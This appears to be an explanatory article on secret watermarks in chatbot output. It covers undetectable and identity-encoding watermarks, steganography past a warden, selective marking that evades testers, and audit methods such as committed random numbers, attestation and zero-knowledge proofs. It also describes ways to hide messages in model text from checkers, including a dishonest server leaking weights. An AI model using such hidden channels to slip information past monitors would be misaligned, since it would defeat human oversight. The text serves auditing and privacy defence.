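"Efficient" means that the tester's computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial as the key gets longer. A test that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary models would therefore flag almost exactly 5% of watermarked ones, so it would be useless for detecting the watermark. Real testers have a harder task than the tester in the game because they usually have no ordinary version of the model to compare with.

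Christ and colleagues proved that a provider can add such a watermark to any language model. Someone with the key can still detect it in any answer that involved enough random choices, and almost never finds it in text written without the key.

### Waiting for enough randomness

The method leaves the first words unmarked. The sampler draws them at random in the ordinary way and keeps a running total of how surprising they are. A word with a probability of one half adds 1 bit, one with a probability of one quarter adds 2 bits, and an almost certain word adds almost nothing.

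Once the total passes a threshold, such as 128 bits, the sampler fixes the text written so far as the prefix. If the tokens average 2 bits each, the prefix is about 64 tokens long. The sampler then feeds the key and the prefix into a pseudorandom function and uses the resulting numbers to choose the rest of the answer.

To simplify the mathematics, Christ and colleagues write each token as a string of zeros and ones. GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens needs 17 digits per token. For each digit, the function returns a number u between 0 and 1, and the sampler writes a 1 if u is no larger than the probability of a 1. If that probability is 0.7 and u is 0.62, it writes a 1. Since u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the sampler writes a 1 exactly 70% of the time, as the ordinary model would.

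The detector has no record of where the prefix ended, so it tries every possible ending. For each one, it recomputes the number u for every bit in the rest of the text, then adds up ln(1/u) for each 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) for each 0. The right prefix gives an unusually high total if the answer is long enough.

### Why repeating a prompt doesn't help

Tests such as the red-green test sample the model many times from the same short context, but with this method a short context never triggers the mark. An answer that names one of four equally likely fruits adds only 2 bits of entropy, so the total stays far below the 128 bits needed. Asking the model to copy a 40-digit number first doesn't help, because the model is almost certain of each digit and copying them adds almost no entropy.

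A longer answer reaches the threshold, but by then its prefix is almost certainly unique. Christ and colleagues show that the chance that a new answer repeats an earlier prefix is at most the number of earlier answers divided by 2¹²⁸. Even after a billion answers, the chance that any two share a prefix is less than one in 10²⁰. Each answer therefore gets fresh numbers that look random to anyone without the key.

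The two-account test would also come out clean, because with 200 choices between two equally likely words, about 100 pairs would match within each account and about 100 between accounts, whether the provider used a shared key, separate keys or no watermark.

Undetectability is a stronger property than preserving the model's word probabilities on average. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) points out that an undetectable watermark always preserves those probabilities, and it lists Aaronson's method among the detectable ones.

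### What the theorem assumes

The proof needs a secure pseudorandom function. Such functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most modern cryptography depends on them, including the cryptography that secures banking and messaging.

Hiding the watermark also depends on the tester having limited computing power. A tester with unlimited computing time could collect a moderate number of answers and try every possible key until one produced suspiciously high scores. For a 128-bit key, a computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

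A provider that wants an undetectable watermark also has to leave short or highly predictable answers unmarked. If it marked answers that carry only 10 bits of surprise, a tester could repeat a prompt often enough to measure how frequently each of the about a thousand likely answers appeared. Christ and colleagues prove that this weakness affects every watermark.

Finally, the watermark stays hidden only if its key stays secret. Anyone who obtains the key can run the detector and easily find the watermark. Access to the provider's detector would have much the same effect, but a provider with a second, secret watermark would not offer a detector for it.

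The theorem covers only the text of the answers. A software mistake, noticeably slower responses or engineers who tell journalists about the watermark could still reveal it.

### Sending secrets past a guard

The idea behind the proof comes from work on steganography, which hides the existence of a message, whereas encryption hides only its content. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) studied how two prisoners could exchange secret messages while a warden read all their letters.

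In one of their methods, the prisoners, Alice and Bob, share a key and count the sentences they have exchanged. To send a secret 1, Alice thinks of a natural next sentence and runs it through a pseudorandom function that depends on the key and the count. She sends the sentence if the result is 1 and tries another if it is 0. She needs two tries on average when she has plenty of sentences to choose from. Bob runs the same function on each sentence he receives and recovers the secret. A warden who could tell these sentences from ordinary ones could also break the pseudorandom function.

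The proof assumes that Alice can keep producing independent, natural sentences. Hopper and colleagues warn that a human may not be able to do this, and that a real warden could exploit that inability. A language model can do it easily because its sampler can draw again as often as necessary.

In the 2009 journal version, Hopper and colleagues also showed that secure steganography requires one-way functions. A cleverer design for hiding messages therefore could not avoid the assumption that Christ and colleagues make.

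### Hiding a name in an email

An undetectable watermark can also contain a message. *Excuse me, sir?* (Zamir, 2024) extends the method by Christ and colleagues so that a model can hide the user's name, the time or part of the prompt in its answer. Zamir asked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to write an email asking a professor for an easier exam. The email was meant to be anonymous, but about 150 words of it contained the user's hidden initials, "OZ".

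Using a separate key for each possible message would again make detection too slow, so Zamir's scheme embeds the message one symbol at a time. The pseudorandom function takes the current symbol as an extra input, and the sampler uses the resulting numbers to choose words until the detector's score for that symbol passes a threshold. The sampler then moves on to the next symbol.

The threshold is low, to save space, so the detector sometimes reads the wrong symbol. The sampler can see this happen because it runs the detector's calculation as it writes. It then sends a third symbol, ←, which works like the backspace key. In the email, the detector read:

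01101←←111←0←11010

The deletions leave 01111 11010, or 15 and 26 in binary. The 15th and 26th letters of the alphabet are O and Z.

In tests on GPT-2, an older model, 100 tokens held about 18 bits on average. Capacity grew steadily with length, so a 31-bit account number would need roughly 180 tokens. But Zamir tested only a version that is undetectable when the provider answers a single query. The full version would need a longer answer, because it must first collect enough randomness for a unique prefix and then mark some text to let the detector find where the prefix ended.

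Cohen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for their scheme with two keys per bit. They prove that if the simple watermark in each block is undetectable, so is the full watermark that encodes the account number. A test that compares accounts therefore can't rule out a watermark that identifies the account.

### Codes that look random

In the original method, the numbers for the marked part depend on the exact prefix, so changing one word of the prefix destroys the whole mark. Deleting a later word shifts the position of everything after it, which largely destroys the mark in the rest of the answer. Christ and colleagues describe a second version that starts again at intervals, so that any long enough unedited passage can be detected, but detection still requires such a passage.

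*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) shows how to make undetectable watermarks more resistant to damage. An error-correcting code adds structure to a message so that a reader can recover the message after part of it is damaged. A pseudorandom code does this with structure that only someone with the key can detect.

In a simplified example, the key is a secret list of 1,000 groups of three positions in a long string of zeros and ones. The software creates a string in which every group contains an even number of 1s, then flips 10% of the digits at random to disguise the pattern. About 76% of the groups still contain an even number of 1s, compared with 50% in a random string. If an editor flips another 10% of the digits, about 631 of the 1,000 groups still contain an even number of 1s. A random string would rarely have more than 532 such groups, so the detector can still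 recognise the code. Real schemes use larger groups, which are harder to discover.

For each answer, the sampler creates a new string of this kind and uses it in place of ordinary random numbers. The text is an imperfect copy of the string, because the sampler follows each digit only as far as the model's probabilities allow. Unlike a watermark that reuses numbers from a fixed secret list, this one never repeats itself in a way a tester could notice.

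Christ and Gunn prove that, in a long enough text, the mark can survive random replacement of any fixed share of the digits below 50%, or random deletion of any fixed share below 100%. These guarantees cover only random damage, and paraphrasing by a person or model is not random.

The stronger mark also needs a stronger assumption, usually that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. The problem is to find a secret string of zeros and ones from many clues, each of which indicates whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of 1s. This is easy if every clue is true, but seems extremely hard if some are false. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) cites a strong version of this assumption as the basis for existing codes.

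*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) shows that any undetectable watermark that survives edits must contain a pseudorandom code, which is a sequence that looks random to users but that the detector can recognise even after someone changes parts of it. For example, if a user asks the model for a random sequence of the words "apple" and "orange", the watermarked sequence must have both properties.

*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) presents improved codes intended to make watermarks survive a small number of edits, even if the editor knows the key. Image-generating software can also use a code to choose the random noise from which a picture starts. According to *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025), this method produced the first provably undetectable watermark for an image model, which its developers also tested in experiments.

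### Could a provider use one today?

The original method is hard to use for text in practice. Gloaguen and colleagues called it "not yet practically viable" in their work on black-box tests, noting that it lacked experimental validation and that earlier research had found it slow to generate text. Because the method works with binary digits, it makes about 17 small choices for every token instead of one.

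A test can also miss a watermark because the text is too short. The table shows estimates of how much text the original method would need with a 128-bit prefix and a detection threshold of five standard deviations, which keeps the overall false-positive rate below about 1%. A typical marked text of the length shown would just reach the threshold.

| Average surprise per token | Tokens in the unmarked prefix | Marked tokens needed | Total |
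|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 64 | 220 | About 285 |
| 1 bit | 128 | 885 | About 1,010 |

Many chatbot answers are shorter than 1,000 tokens, and an identifying mark would need more text than these simple marks do. A provider could shorten the prefix, but a tester would then be more likely to see the same prefix twice.

Checking excerpts also takes a lot of computing. The excerpt version of the detector tries every possible start and end of the hidden prefix, then scores the text that follows. A 300-token excerpt has about 5,100 binary digits, so this takes roughly 22 billion calculations. At the speed assumed earlier, one processor core would need about 37 minutes, which is too slow for routine scanning.

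Users can also remove an undetectable mark without knowing whether it was there. Christ and colleagues describe a user who asks the model for one token, adds it to the prompt, asks for the next, and so on. Each request starts a new answer, and a one-token answer never contains enough randomness for the marking to begin. At GPT-4's prices in 2023, an 8,000-token text would have cost about $960 this way instead of $0.48. A cheaper method is to ask the model to put an emoji between every two words, then delete the emojis. This works against many watermarks, though it may affect the quality of the writing.

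A provider might accept a watermark that is somewhat harder for it to detect if outsiders find it much harder to detect. Gloaguen and colleagues modified Aaronson's method so that it marks a word only if the preceding few words were surprising enough. As they raised the required level of surprise, their black-box test weakened faster than the provider's detector did. This version has not been proven undetectable, but a provider that wants to keep a watermark secret only needs to defeat the tests that people actually run.

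No major provider is known to use a provably undetectable text watermark. SynthID-Text, which Google and Anthropic use in different versions, depends on a short run of preceding tokens and does not wait for a unique prefix. Mistral uses several keys, but that is not enough to make its watermark provably undetectable either. When Gloaguen and colleagues switched at random between three keys in an early type of watermark, their test still detected it on all three models they tried. OpenAI's textGrain limits how much the key can influence each word, but no published proof appears to show that it meets the definition by Christ and colleagues. However, a company with a secret watermark would be unlikely to disclose its method.

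### Marking one account in 10,000

A provider doesn't need advanced cryptography to get past a test. It can use an ordinary watermark and apply it only to certain accounts.

Suppose a provider marks one account in 10,000, and testers check 1,000 accounts chosen at random with a test that never makes a mistake. The chance that they miss every marked account is (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. They would need to check about 30,000 accounts to have a 95% chance of including at least one marked account.

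| Share of accounts marked | Chance that 1,000 random accounts include none | Accounts needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 3 million |

If a provider marks one in every N accounts, testers need to check about 3N random accounts for a 95% chance of including a marked one. If they find nothing in 1,000 random accounts, they can say with 95% confidence only that the provider marks fewer than about 3 in 1,000. For a service with 1.2 billion users, that could still be about 3.6 million people. If the provider marked only 50 users of interest to an agency, testers would need about 72 million random accounts for the same chance of including one.

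Real tests are also imperfect. The 30,000 accounts would include about three marked ones on average, but a test with a 1% false-positive rate would also flag about 300 unmarked ones, so the testers would have to retest every flagged account. With the red-green test, the first round alone would take about 270 million queries and cost as much as $90,000. A provider would probably notice the same odd questions about fruit coming from thousands of accounts.

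A random sample of accounts is hard to get. Testers usually open new accounts, whereas an agency would be interested in particular people's existing accounts. Testing 30,000 new accounts could therefore miss a watermark the provider had put on every journalist's account. People who think they might be targets would do better to test their own accounts, preferably with prompts like the ones they normally use.

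Some kinds of selective marking hide a watermark better than others. When Gloaguen and colleagues switched the watermark off for every second, third or fifth query, their tests still found nearly all the watermarks, because the remaining marked answers revealed a pattern. Switching off a fixed-list watermark for a random 5% of tokens was more effective and hid a list of 2,048 numbers from the test. Marking only some accounts hides the watermark better still, because someone with an unmarked account never receives marked text.

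### Marks that depend on the topic or date

A provider could also mark only answers about a particular subject, such as a planned protest or a leaked document. Testers who ask about fruit would then find no watermark, even from a marked account. They can try sensitive topics, but not every name, place and phrase that might trigger the mark.

A test can also miss a watermark that is active only some of the time. If a provider switches on a watermark for one week, a test on a single day each month has about a 23% chance of falling in that week. A clean result doesn't rule out later watermarking either, since a provider can change its sampler the next day without users noticing.

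The probabilities of meeting each of these conditions multiply. Suppose a provider marks one account in 10,000, for one week in a 30-day month, on one of 50 topics that testers consider plausible. A test with a random account, day and topic then has about a one in 2.1 million chance of finding the mark. Testers would need about 6.4 million such tests for a 95% chance of finding it.

### What a test can refute or confirm

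A clean test is still some evidence that a provider has no secret watermark. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 providers secretly watermark their output. Suppose 15 of them use ordinary watermarks on all accounts and 5 use undetectable or selective ones. If a test finds 12 of the 15 ordinary watermarks and raises no false alarms, 988 providers pass, and 8 of them have a secret watermark. A clean result therefore lowers the estimated probability of a secret watermark from 2% to about 0.8%. If all 20 used undetectable watermarks, the probability would stay at about 2%.

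The table shows how far testing can settle the claims that a provider might make.

| Claim | Can a test refute it? | Can a test confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| None of our text is watermarked | Yes, with one clear and repeatable detection | No |
| Our text is watermarked | Not reliably, because the test may miss the mark | Yes, for the output tested |
| All accounts share one key | Yes, if unrelated accounts have different, stable patterns | Only for the accounts tested, and only for the mark that the test can detect |
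| The watermark does not identify users | Yes, if the pattern encodes an account number or differs for each user | No |
| No agency has the key | No | No |

A positive result is more informative than a clean one because one well-supported detection disproves a general denial. For example, the two-account test could disprove Anthropic's statement that its mark can't be traced to a person. But even if the two accounts received matching answers, longer answers could still contain a second, undetectable mark.

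Testing more prompts can't prove that there is no watermark, because the output doesn't contain the evidence needed. To confirm a provider's denial, someone would have to check how its system chooses words, for example by having the provider commit in advance to the random numbers that its sampler will use.

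## What could inspection from inside confirm?

An inspector who can read the sampler, the code that picks a model's words, can look for a watermark there instead of inferring one from thousands of answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors who see only prompts and outputs can find some failures but struggle to explain them or to show that no others remain. It calls for access to a model's weights, internal calculations, code, documentation and deployment details, and to the company's own test results. For covert watermarks, the weights usually matter less than the rest, because the mark is normally in the sampler and any list of customers' keys is in a database.

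### Code, keys and records

An inspector can trace every input to the function that supplies the sampler's random numbers. If those inputs include an account number, a topic label or a date, the provider can mark some users' text differently or mark only some answers. Reading the code could expose an undisclosed watermark, an account number hidden in the text or selective marking. It could also expose a watermark that is mathematically proven to be undetectable, because the proof covers only detection from the output. The inspector also has to check every step between the sampler and the user's screen, since another program could add a watermark by swapping synonyms after sampling.

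The code inspected also has to be the code the servers run. Britain had this problem with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. From 2010 a centre in Banbury, which Huawei paid for and British officials supervised, examined the source code of the company's products. In 2018 its oversight board reported that the centre still couldn't confirm that the code it read was the code running in British networks. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which the inspector compiles the source code independently and gets a program file identical to the company's. The inspector still needs evidence that the servers are running that file.

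A list of all watermark keys, with the rule for choosing among them, would reveal key binding. Aremu and colleagues recommend that providers disclose how many people or organisations share each key, how long each assignment lasts and who can use the detectors. Changing a customer's key every month offers little protection if the provider keeps a record linking the old keys to the new ones, so an inspector would also have to look for that record. A provider can have a legitimate reason to use several keys, as Mistral does, so the inspector would need to confirm that nothing about the customer affects which key the sampler picks.

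An inspector could find an agency's undisclosed access by comparing the accounts in the detector's logs with the provider's list of eligible users. Anthropic's list includes selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output. The EU Code makes providers delete submitted texts, so the logs can't show what an agency checked. They also wouldn't show any checks the agency ran on its own detector with a copied key. Records of key exports from secure storage might reveal the copying, unless the agency stole the key another way.

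Contracts and payment records could expose a voluntary deal between the provider and an agency, including one that gives government staff a special key. Only a few employees might know about a secret order, and a gag order could stop them from telling the inspector. An inspector should therefore interview the lawyers and also the engineers who maintain the sampler and the keys.

### Auditors who need permission

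A private auditor sees only what the company agrees to show. In 2025 OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, unusually deep access for its evaluation of GPT-5. METR saw some of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a list of factual questions about how it had developed the model. An auditor could use a similar list to ask how many watermark keys exist. However, METR had to rely on OpenAI's answers, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before METR published it.

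Audits can also miss a problem because they examine procedures rather than events. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC told the US Federal Trade Commission that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. But during the two years that PwC reviewed, Facebook had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users. An audit that confirms only that a provider has a policy against tracking customers could miss actual tracking in the same way.

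### What EU authorities can demand

Public authorities in the EU don't need a provider's consent to inspect. Commitment 4 of the EU Code requires signatories to document how they comply, to test their watermarks and detectors before launch and regularly afterwards, and to train the staff responsible. Signatories must provide the documentation and access to their marking and detection systems if they receive a reasoned request from a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks whether products follow EU law.

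Bontcheva and colleagues ask for only a high-level description of how a company complies, so the documentation may not mention how many keys the company has. The required tests measure how well the disclosed mark works on texts of different lengths and subjects, and after editing, but do not check for a second mark. Companies can use their own benchmarks until the EU recognises common ones, and can choose whether to involve independent experts. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects much to depend on how the authorities assess compliance in practice.

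The law gives authorities stronger powers than the Code does. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) lets them demand technical documents, inspect premises without warning, reverse-engineer products and obtain samples under a cover identity. An authority could presumably open ordinary-looking accounts under cover identities and compare their output, and the provider would not know which accounts to leave unmarked.

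The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gave these powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI. The AI Office can also order a company to explain its AI system, give access to it and preserve data. During an inspection, its officials can copy records, question staff and seal offices, and it can appoint outside auditors to help. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day.

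The AI Office is normally responsible for supervising Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the Office has exclusive responsibility when the same company, or companies in the same group, develop both the model and the system built on it. According to Digital Policy Alert, this has applied since 2 August 2026. National authorities generally supervise apps that other companies build on these models.

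Even so, the AI Office may have difficulty getting the most useful evidence. Article 74 of the EU's AI Act gives authorities an explicit right to see source code only for high-risk systems, such as some used in policing or recruitment, and only when other checks have proved insufficient. An ordinary chatbot usually isn't high-risk. The AI Office could argue that its general power to demand access to a system covers the sampler, but a provider could challenge this in court. Its officials can enter only premises in the EU, and an American company may well keep its keys and engineers in the United States. The office would then have to rely on remote inspections and orders for access.

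The purpose of an inspection also limits what it covers. Article 50(2) requires a working mark but does not forbid a second one. The AI Office could still investigate whether a mark contains information that the detector does not show, since hiding it would break the Code. A national data protection authority has a more direct reason to ask about identifying marks. EU data protection law lets it demand all the information it needs for its work and inspect the equipment that processes personal data.

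The AI Office can also make a provider's promise binding. If it opened a case and the provider offered to use one key for all customers, it could accept the offer in a published decision and later fine the provider for breaking the commitment. The commitment would have to help the provider comply with the AI Act, so the AI Office could not demand it merely because users were worried.

### Has any authority inspected a watermark?

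No authority appears to have published an inspection of a provider's text watermark. The transition period for older systems ended only on 2 December 2026, so there has been little time for one. The Commission also has separate powers over general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August the Commission has been able to evaluate a model before release and restrict its market access.

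The first known step came on 24 August, when the AI Office sent formal questions to providers of general-purpose models, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The subjects he lists are general duties, such as preparing documentation and appointing an EU representative, not watermarks. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel, either of which could give it a reason to look at a particular company's keys.

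### When the state inspects for state surveillance

An inspector may have little incentive to expose a secret arrangement that serves the inspector's own government. In the mid-1990s, for example, Swiss federal police investigated the allegations against Crypto AG and found no proof, although Switzerland's intelligence service already knew they were true.

The AI Office is more independent than a national ministry, because the European Commission doesn't run a police force or a spy agency. But the Office's exclusive responsibility doesn't extend to AI systems used for law enforcement or border management, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for national security. Supervision therefore tends to fall to the member state where that state is most likely to be involved. If the Office needs access to a public authority's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority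 has to assist it.

A body that already oversees intelligence agencies could inspect the agencies rather than the provider. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, checks how agencies use their surveillance powers and has access to secret records. The commissioner could ask an agency whether it holds any watermark keys, including stolen ones that the provider doesn't know about. The public would still have to trust a redacted report. Inspectors from several countries would be harder for one government to influence, although governments might refuse to show them classified orders.

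### Committing to random numbers in advance

Technical proofs try to reduce the need to trust an inspector. One method fixes the sampler's random numbers before the model sees the prompt, so that the provider cannot secretly use a watermark key instead. It could work like this:

1. The provider picks a random number and sends the user its hash, a short code that fixes the number without revealing it.
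2. The user's device sends a random number of its own with the prompt.
3. The sampler combines the two into a seed, which determines every random draw in the answer.
4. An auditor later selects some answers. The provider reveals its numbers, and the auditor checks them against the hashes and runs the model again with the same prompts and seeds.

In the ferry sentence, the published rule might assign draws below 0.5 to "settled", draws between 0.5 and 0.8 to "rolled" and higher draws to "drifted". If the seed gives a draw of 0.62, the next word should be "rolled". An answer with "settled" would show that something else had influenced the choice. The auditor checks each word using the preceding words of the real answer, so one mismatch doesn't invalidate the checks on later words.

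If the provider chose all the random numbers itself, it could generate them from a secret key and later test any text against them. With the user's number mixed in, it would need a stored record for each answer, so tracing a text would again depend on logs.

Even when a provider is honest, a rerun won't match the original output perfectly, because different chips round numbers differently and a random draw near the boundary between two words can then pick the other word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) handles this by measuring how far each word is from the one the rerun predicts. They report that more than 98% of words usually match when the seed is the same. With 300 tokens of output, their test could almost perfectly distinguish an honest model from one secretly compressed to 4-bit numbers.

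A watermark that replaced the random draws would stand out more clearly. Suppose an answer has 30 points where the choice is as open as in the ferry sentence. A watermarked sampler would match the expected word by chance 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), so about 19 of the 30 words would differ from those expected. An undetectable watermark would produce the same mismatch, because the auditor compares the words with those the known seed should produce rather than looking for a pattern.

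A weaker mark could be mistaken for rounding error. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how much information a dishonest server could hide in ordinary answers. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the paper's check cut the amount to less than 0.5% of what the server could otherwise send, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. That is a strong defence against theft of the model, which takes up many gigabytes, but an account number needs only 31 bits. If a server could still hide a twentieth of a bit in each token, it could send the account number in 620 tokens.

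Providers in the EU must mark their text, so they can't use unmarked random numbers. They could instead publish a hash of their official watermark key and show the key to the auditor in confidence. The auditor would rerun each answer with that key and the agreed seed. If the reruns matched the original answers for all accounts, the provider would have used the same key for all of them, and there would be little room for a second mark in the sampler.

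The auditor would still need to check about 30,000 answers if the provider secretly marked one in 10,000. People who fear that they are targets could submit the answers they received for checking. The auditor would also need to see the full prompt, including any hidden instructions, and use a trusted copy of the model. A watermark trained into the weights, or one that came from a hidden instruction to favour certain words, would also appear in the rerun and so pass the check. No major chatbot provider is known to offer outside auditors this kind of check.

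### Proving which software a server runs

Attestation addresses the problem the British centre had with Huawei. A chip in the server measures the software when it starts and signs the result, so a remote user can see which program is running. *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes the best-known AI example, Apple's system for handling requests too demanding for an iPhone.

Apple adds the hash of each version of the server software to a public log that it can extend but not secretly change. Before sending a request, the phone obtains a signed hash of the server's software and checks that the log contains it. The phone then encrypts the request so that only servers with matching software can read it. Apple also publishes the software, which researchers can run on a Mac and inspect for anything suspicious. It offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious security flaws.

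If a chatbot provider used such a system and ran a special version of its software for an investigation, it would have to add that version to the log, or users' devices would reject the server. The logged software could still contain a watermark, so somebody has to read the code to check. The provider could also send a secret key to the server after it starts, and the measurement of the software might not cover that key. To support a claim that everyone shares one key, the provider would need to log software that contains the key's hash and refuses any other key.

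Apple's design also makes key binding difficult, because the server can't easily give a personal key to a customer it can't identify. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and an anonymous credential shows that the user is entitled to the service without giving a name. This would be harder to copy for providers whose chatbots remember past conversations, because those chatbots have to connect each request to an account.

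Users still have to trust the hardware, and Apple makes both the chips and the software. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the secret attestation keys from Intel and AMD servers using equipment that costs less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which a provider or its cloud partner has. An organisation that stole such a key could sign false measurements. Google and Meta announced systems similar to Apple's in 2025 for some of their AI features, but the main chatbots don't appear to offer users this protection for all conversations.

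### Proofs that keep the key secret

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. A provider could publish hashes of its model's weights and its watermark key. With each answer, it would send a proof that a model with those weights and a sampler with that key produced exactly those words. Anna and Ben could then confirm that their answers used the same key without learning the key itself. They would not need an inspector or special hardware.

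The difficulty is that the proofs are slow to make. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported in *zkLLM* that their system took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes and took seconds to check. In *zkGPT*, Qu and colleagues (2025) reported proving a run of GPT-2, a model about a hundred times smaller, in less than 25 seconds. An ordinary run of either model takes a second or less on similar hardware.

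Providers therefore can't practically prove every chatbot answer, but they might be able to prove a sample. At 15 minutes each, 30,000 answers would take 7,500 hours of computing, or about three days on 100 processors. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, this would cost $15,000. Proofs for the largest commercial models would cost far more. These systems were built to prove the model's calculations, so a provider would have to add a proof for the sampler. It would also have to commit to its random numbers, because otherwise it could choose them to hide a second mark.

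### Watermarks that anyone can check

*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for the kind of watermark Aaronson had wanted, with a private key to insert it and a public key to read it. The model first writes a passage as usual. The software then hashes the passage, signs the hash with the private key, and hides the signature, one bit at a time, in the text that follows.

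To hide each bit of the signature, the model writes a short block of words and the software hashes it to a 1 or a 0. If the result matches the bit, the software keeps the block. Otherwise the model writes another. This takes two tries per bit on average. A reader can hash the blocks to recover the signature and use the public key to check it against the opening passage, but can't forge the mark with that key alone.

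With a public detection key, the provider would no longer control who can detect the watermark. The police officers in Filan's example could test the letter themselves, and an agency would gain nothing by secretly obtaining the key. If texts from unrelated accounts all passed the test with the same public key, that watermark could not be using a separate key for each customer. The text could still contain another watermark that only the provider could read.

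The method needs long passages. If a signature has about 330 bits and each bit takes a block of five tokens, the part of the text that carries the signature is alone 1,650 tokens long, over eight times the length at which the EU Code requires a watermark. Changing a word in the signed opening invalidates the signature, so a reader needs at least one unedited signed passage. The public detector would also help people evade detection, as Aaronson had warned.

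### Publishing retired keys

A provider could keep its current key secret and publish it after replacing it. Anyone could then use the old key to check texts from the period when it was active. The provider would have to publish the key's hash on the day it started using the key, so that it couldn't invent a key afterwards.

Suppose 1,000 people each submit a long answer from that period, and the detector recognises 99.9% of texts marked with the published key. About 999 answers should match, but only about 989 would if the provider had secretly given ten of those people their own keys. Those ten could then test more of their old answers, and repeated failures would be hard to explain by chance. Shorter texts would be much less useful. At the 95% detection rate reported for OpenAI's watermark on 400-token passages, about 50 of the 1,000 would fail anyway, so ten more would hardly be noticeable.

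This check requires few resources, but it comes too late to protect anyone whose texts an agency has already traced. It also can't find a second mark that the provider added alongside the first. Once the key is public, anyone can forge the old mark, so a match proves something only if there is independent evidence of the text's date. Forgeries would make the provider's detector less reliable on older content. Publishing the key would also make it easier to expose people who had quietly used AI. No major provider is known to publish its retired text watermark keys.

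### Running the model at home

Running an open-weight model on one's own computer avoids any watermark added by the provider's sampler, but not a watermark built into the weights. The provider also receives no prompts and can't assign the user a key.

*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can learn to produce a watermark from examples of marked text. The mark then appears even with an ordinary sampler, although further training on unmarked text can remove it. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that adds small secret changes to the model's last layer, making some words slightly more likely and others slightly less. Someone who knows the changes can look for their effect in the output.

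Such a mark can identify the model but not the person who downloaded it, because everyone has the same file. To identify individuals, the company would have to give each person a different file. Two people could discover this in a few minutes by comparing their files' hashes.

Open weights also make it easier to check a hosted service, because testers can compare its answers with those of an unaltered copy. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) did this for 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 produced answers that differed statistically from the original model's. Their test can't show whether a watermark, compression or some other change caused the difference, and an undetectable watermark would pass it. If the host also committed to its random numbers, anyone with suitable hardware could rerun an answer without asking for secret access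 to the model.

### Comparing the methods

The technical methods can't prove that no agency has a provider's secret key, because copying a key changes neither the software nor the output. Only records and witnesses can provide evidence on that point, and they can't rule out an undiscovered theft.

| Method | Claim it can confirm | Trust it still requires | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
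| Inspection of code, keys and records | The inspected system has no undisclosed or identifying mark | The inspector is independent, the records are complete and the servers run the inspected code | High for each visit | EU authorities have many of the powers; no watermark inspection is known |
| Committed random numbers with reruns | The sampler added no substantial hidden mark to the answers checked | The auditor has the real model and the full prompt | About the cost of generating the sampled answers again | Research software exists; no major chatbot is known to offer it |
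| Attestation with a public log | The server runs a particular published program | The hardware is secure and someone has examined the program | High to set up, low per answer | Apple uses it; the main chatbots do not offer it for all conversations |
| Zero-knowledge proof | An answer came from the stated model, sampler and key | The proof covers the sampler and its random numbers | Up to 15 minutes of computing for a mid-sized model | Research stage |
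| Publicly checkable watermark | The public mark is present and uses a shared key | The text contains no other mark | Long texts and about two tries per hidden bit | Research stage |
| Publication of retired keys | Past texts from different accounts carried the same mark | The provider published the key's hash in advance and added no second mark | Low, but old marks become easy to forge | Possible now; no major provider is known to do it |
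| Open-weight model run locally | The provider's sampler did not mark the text | The weights contain no mark | The user's own hardware | Available now |
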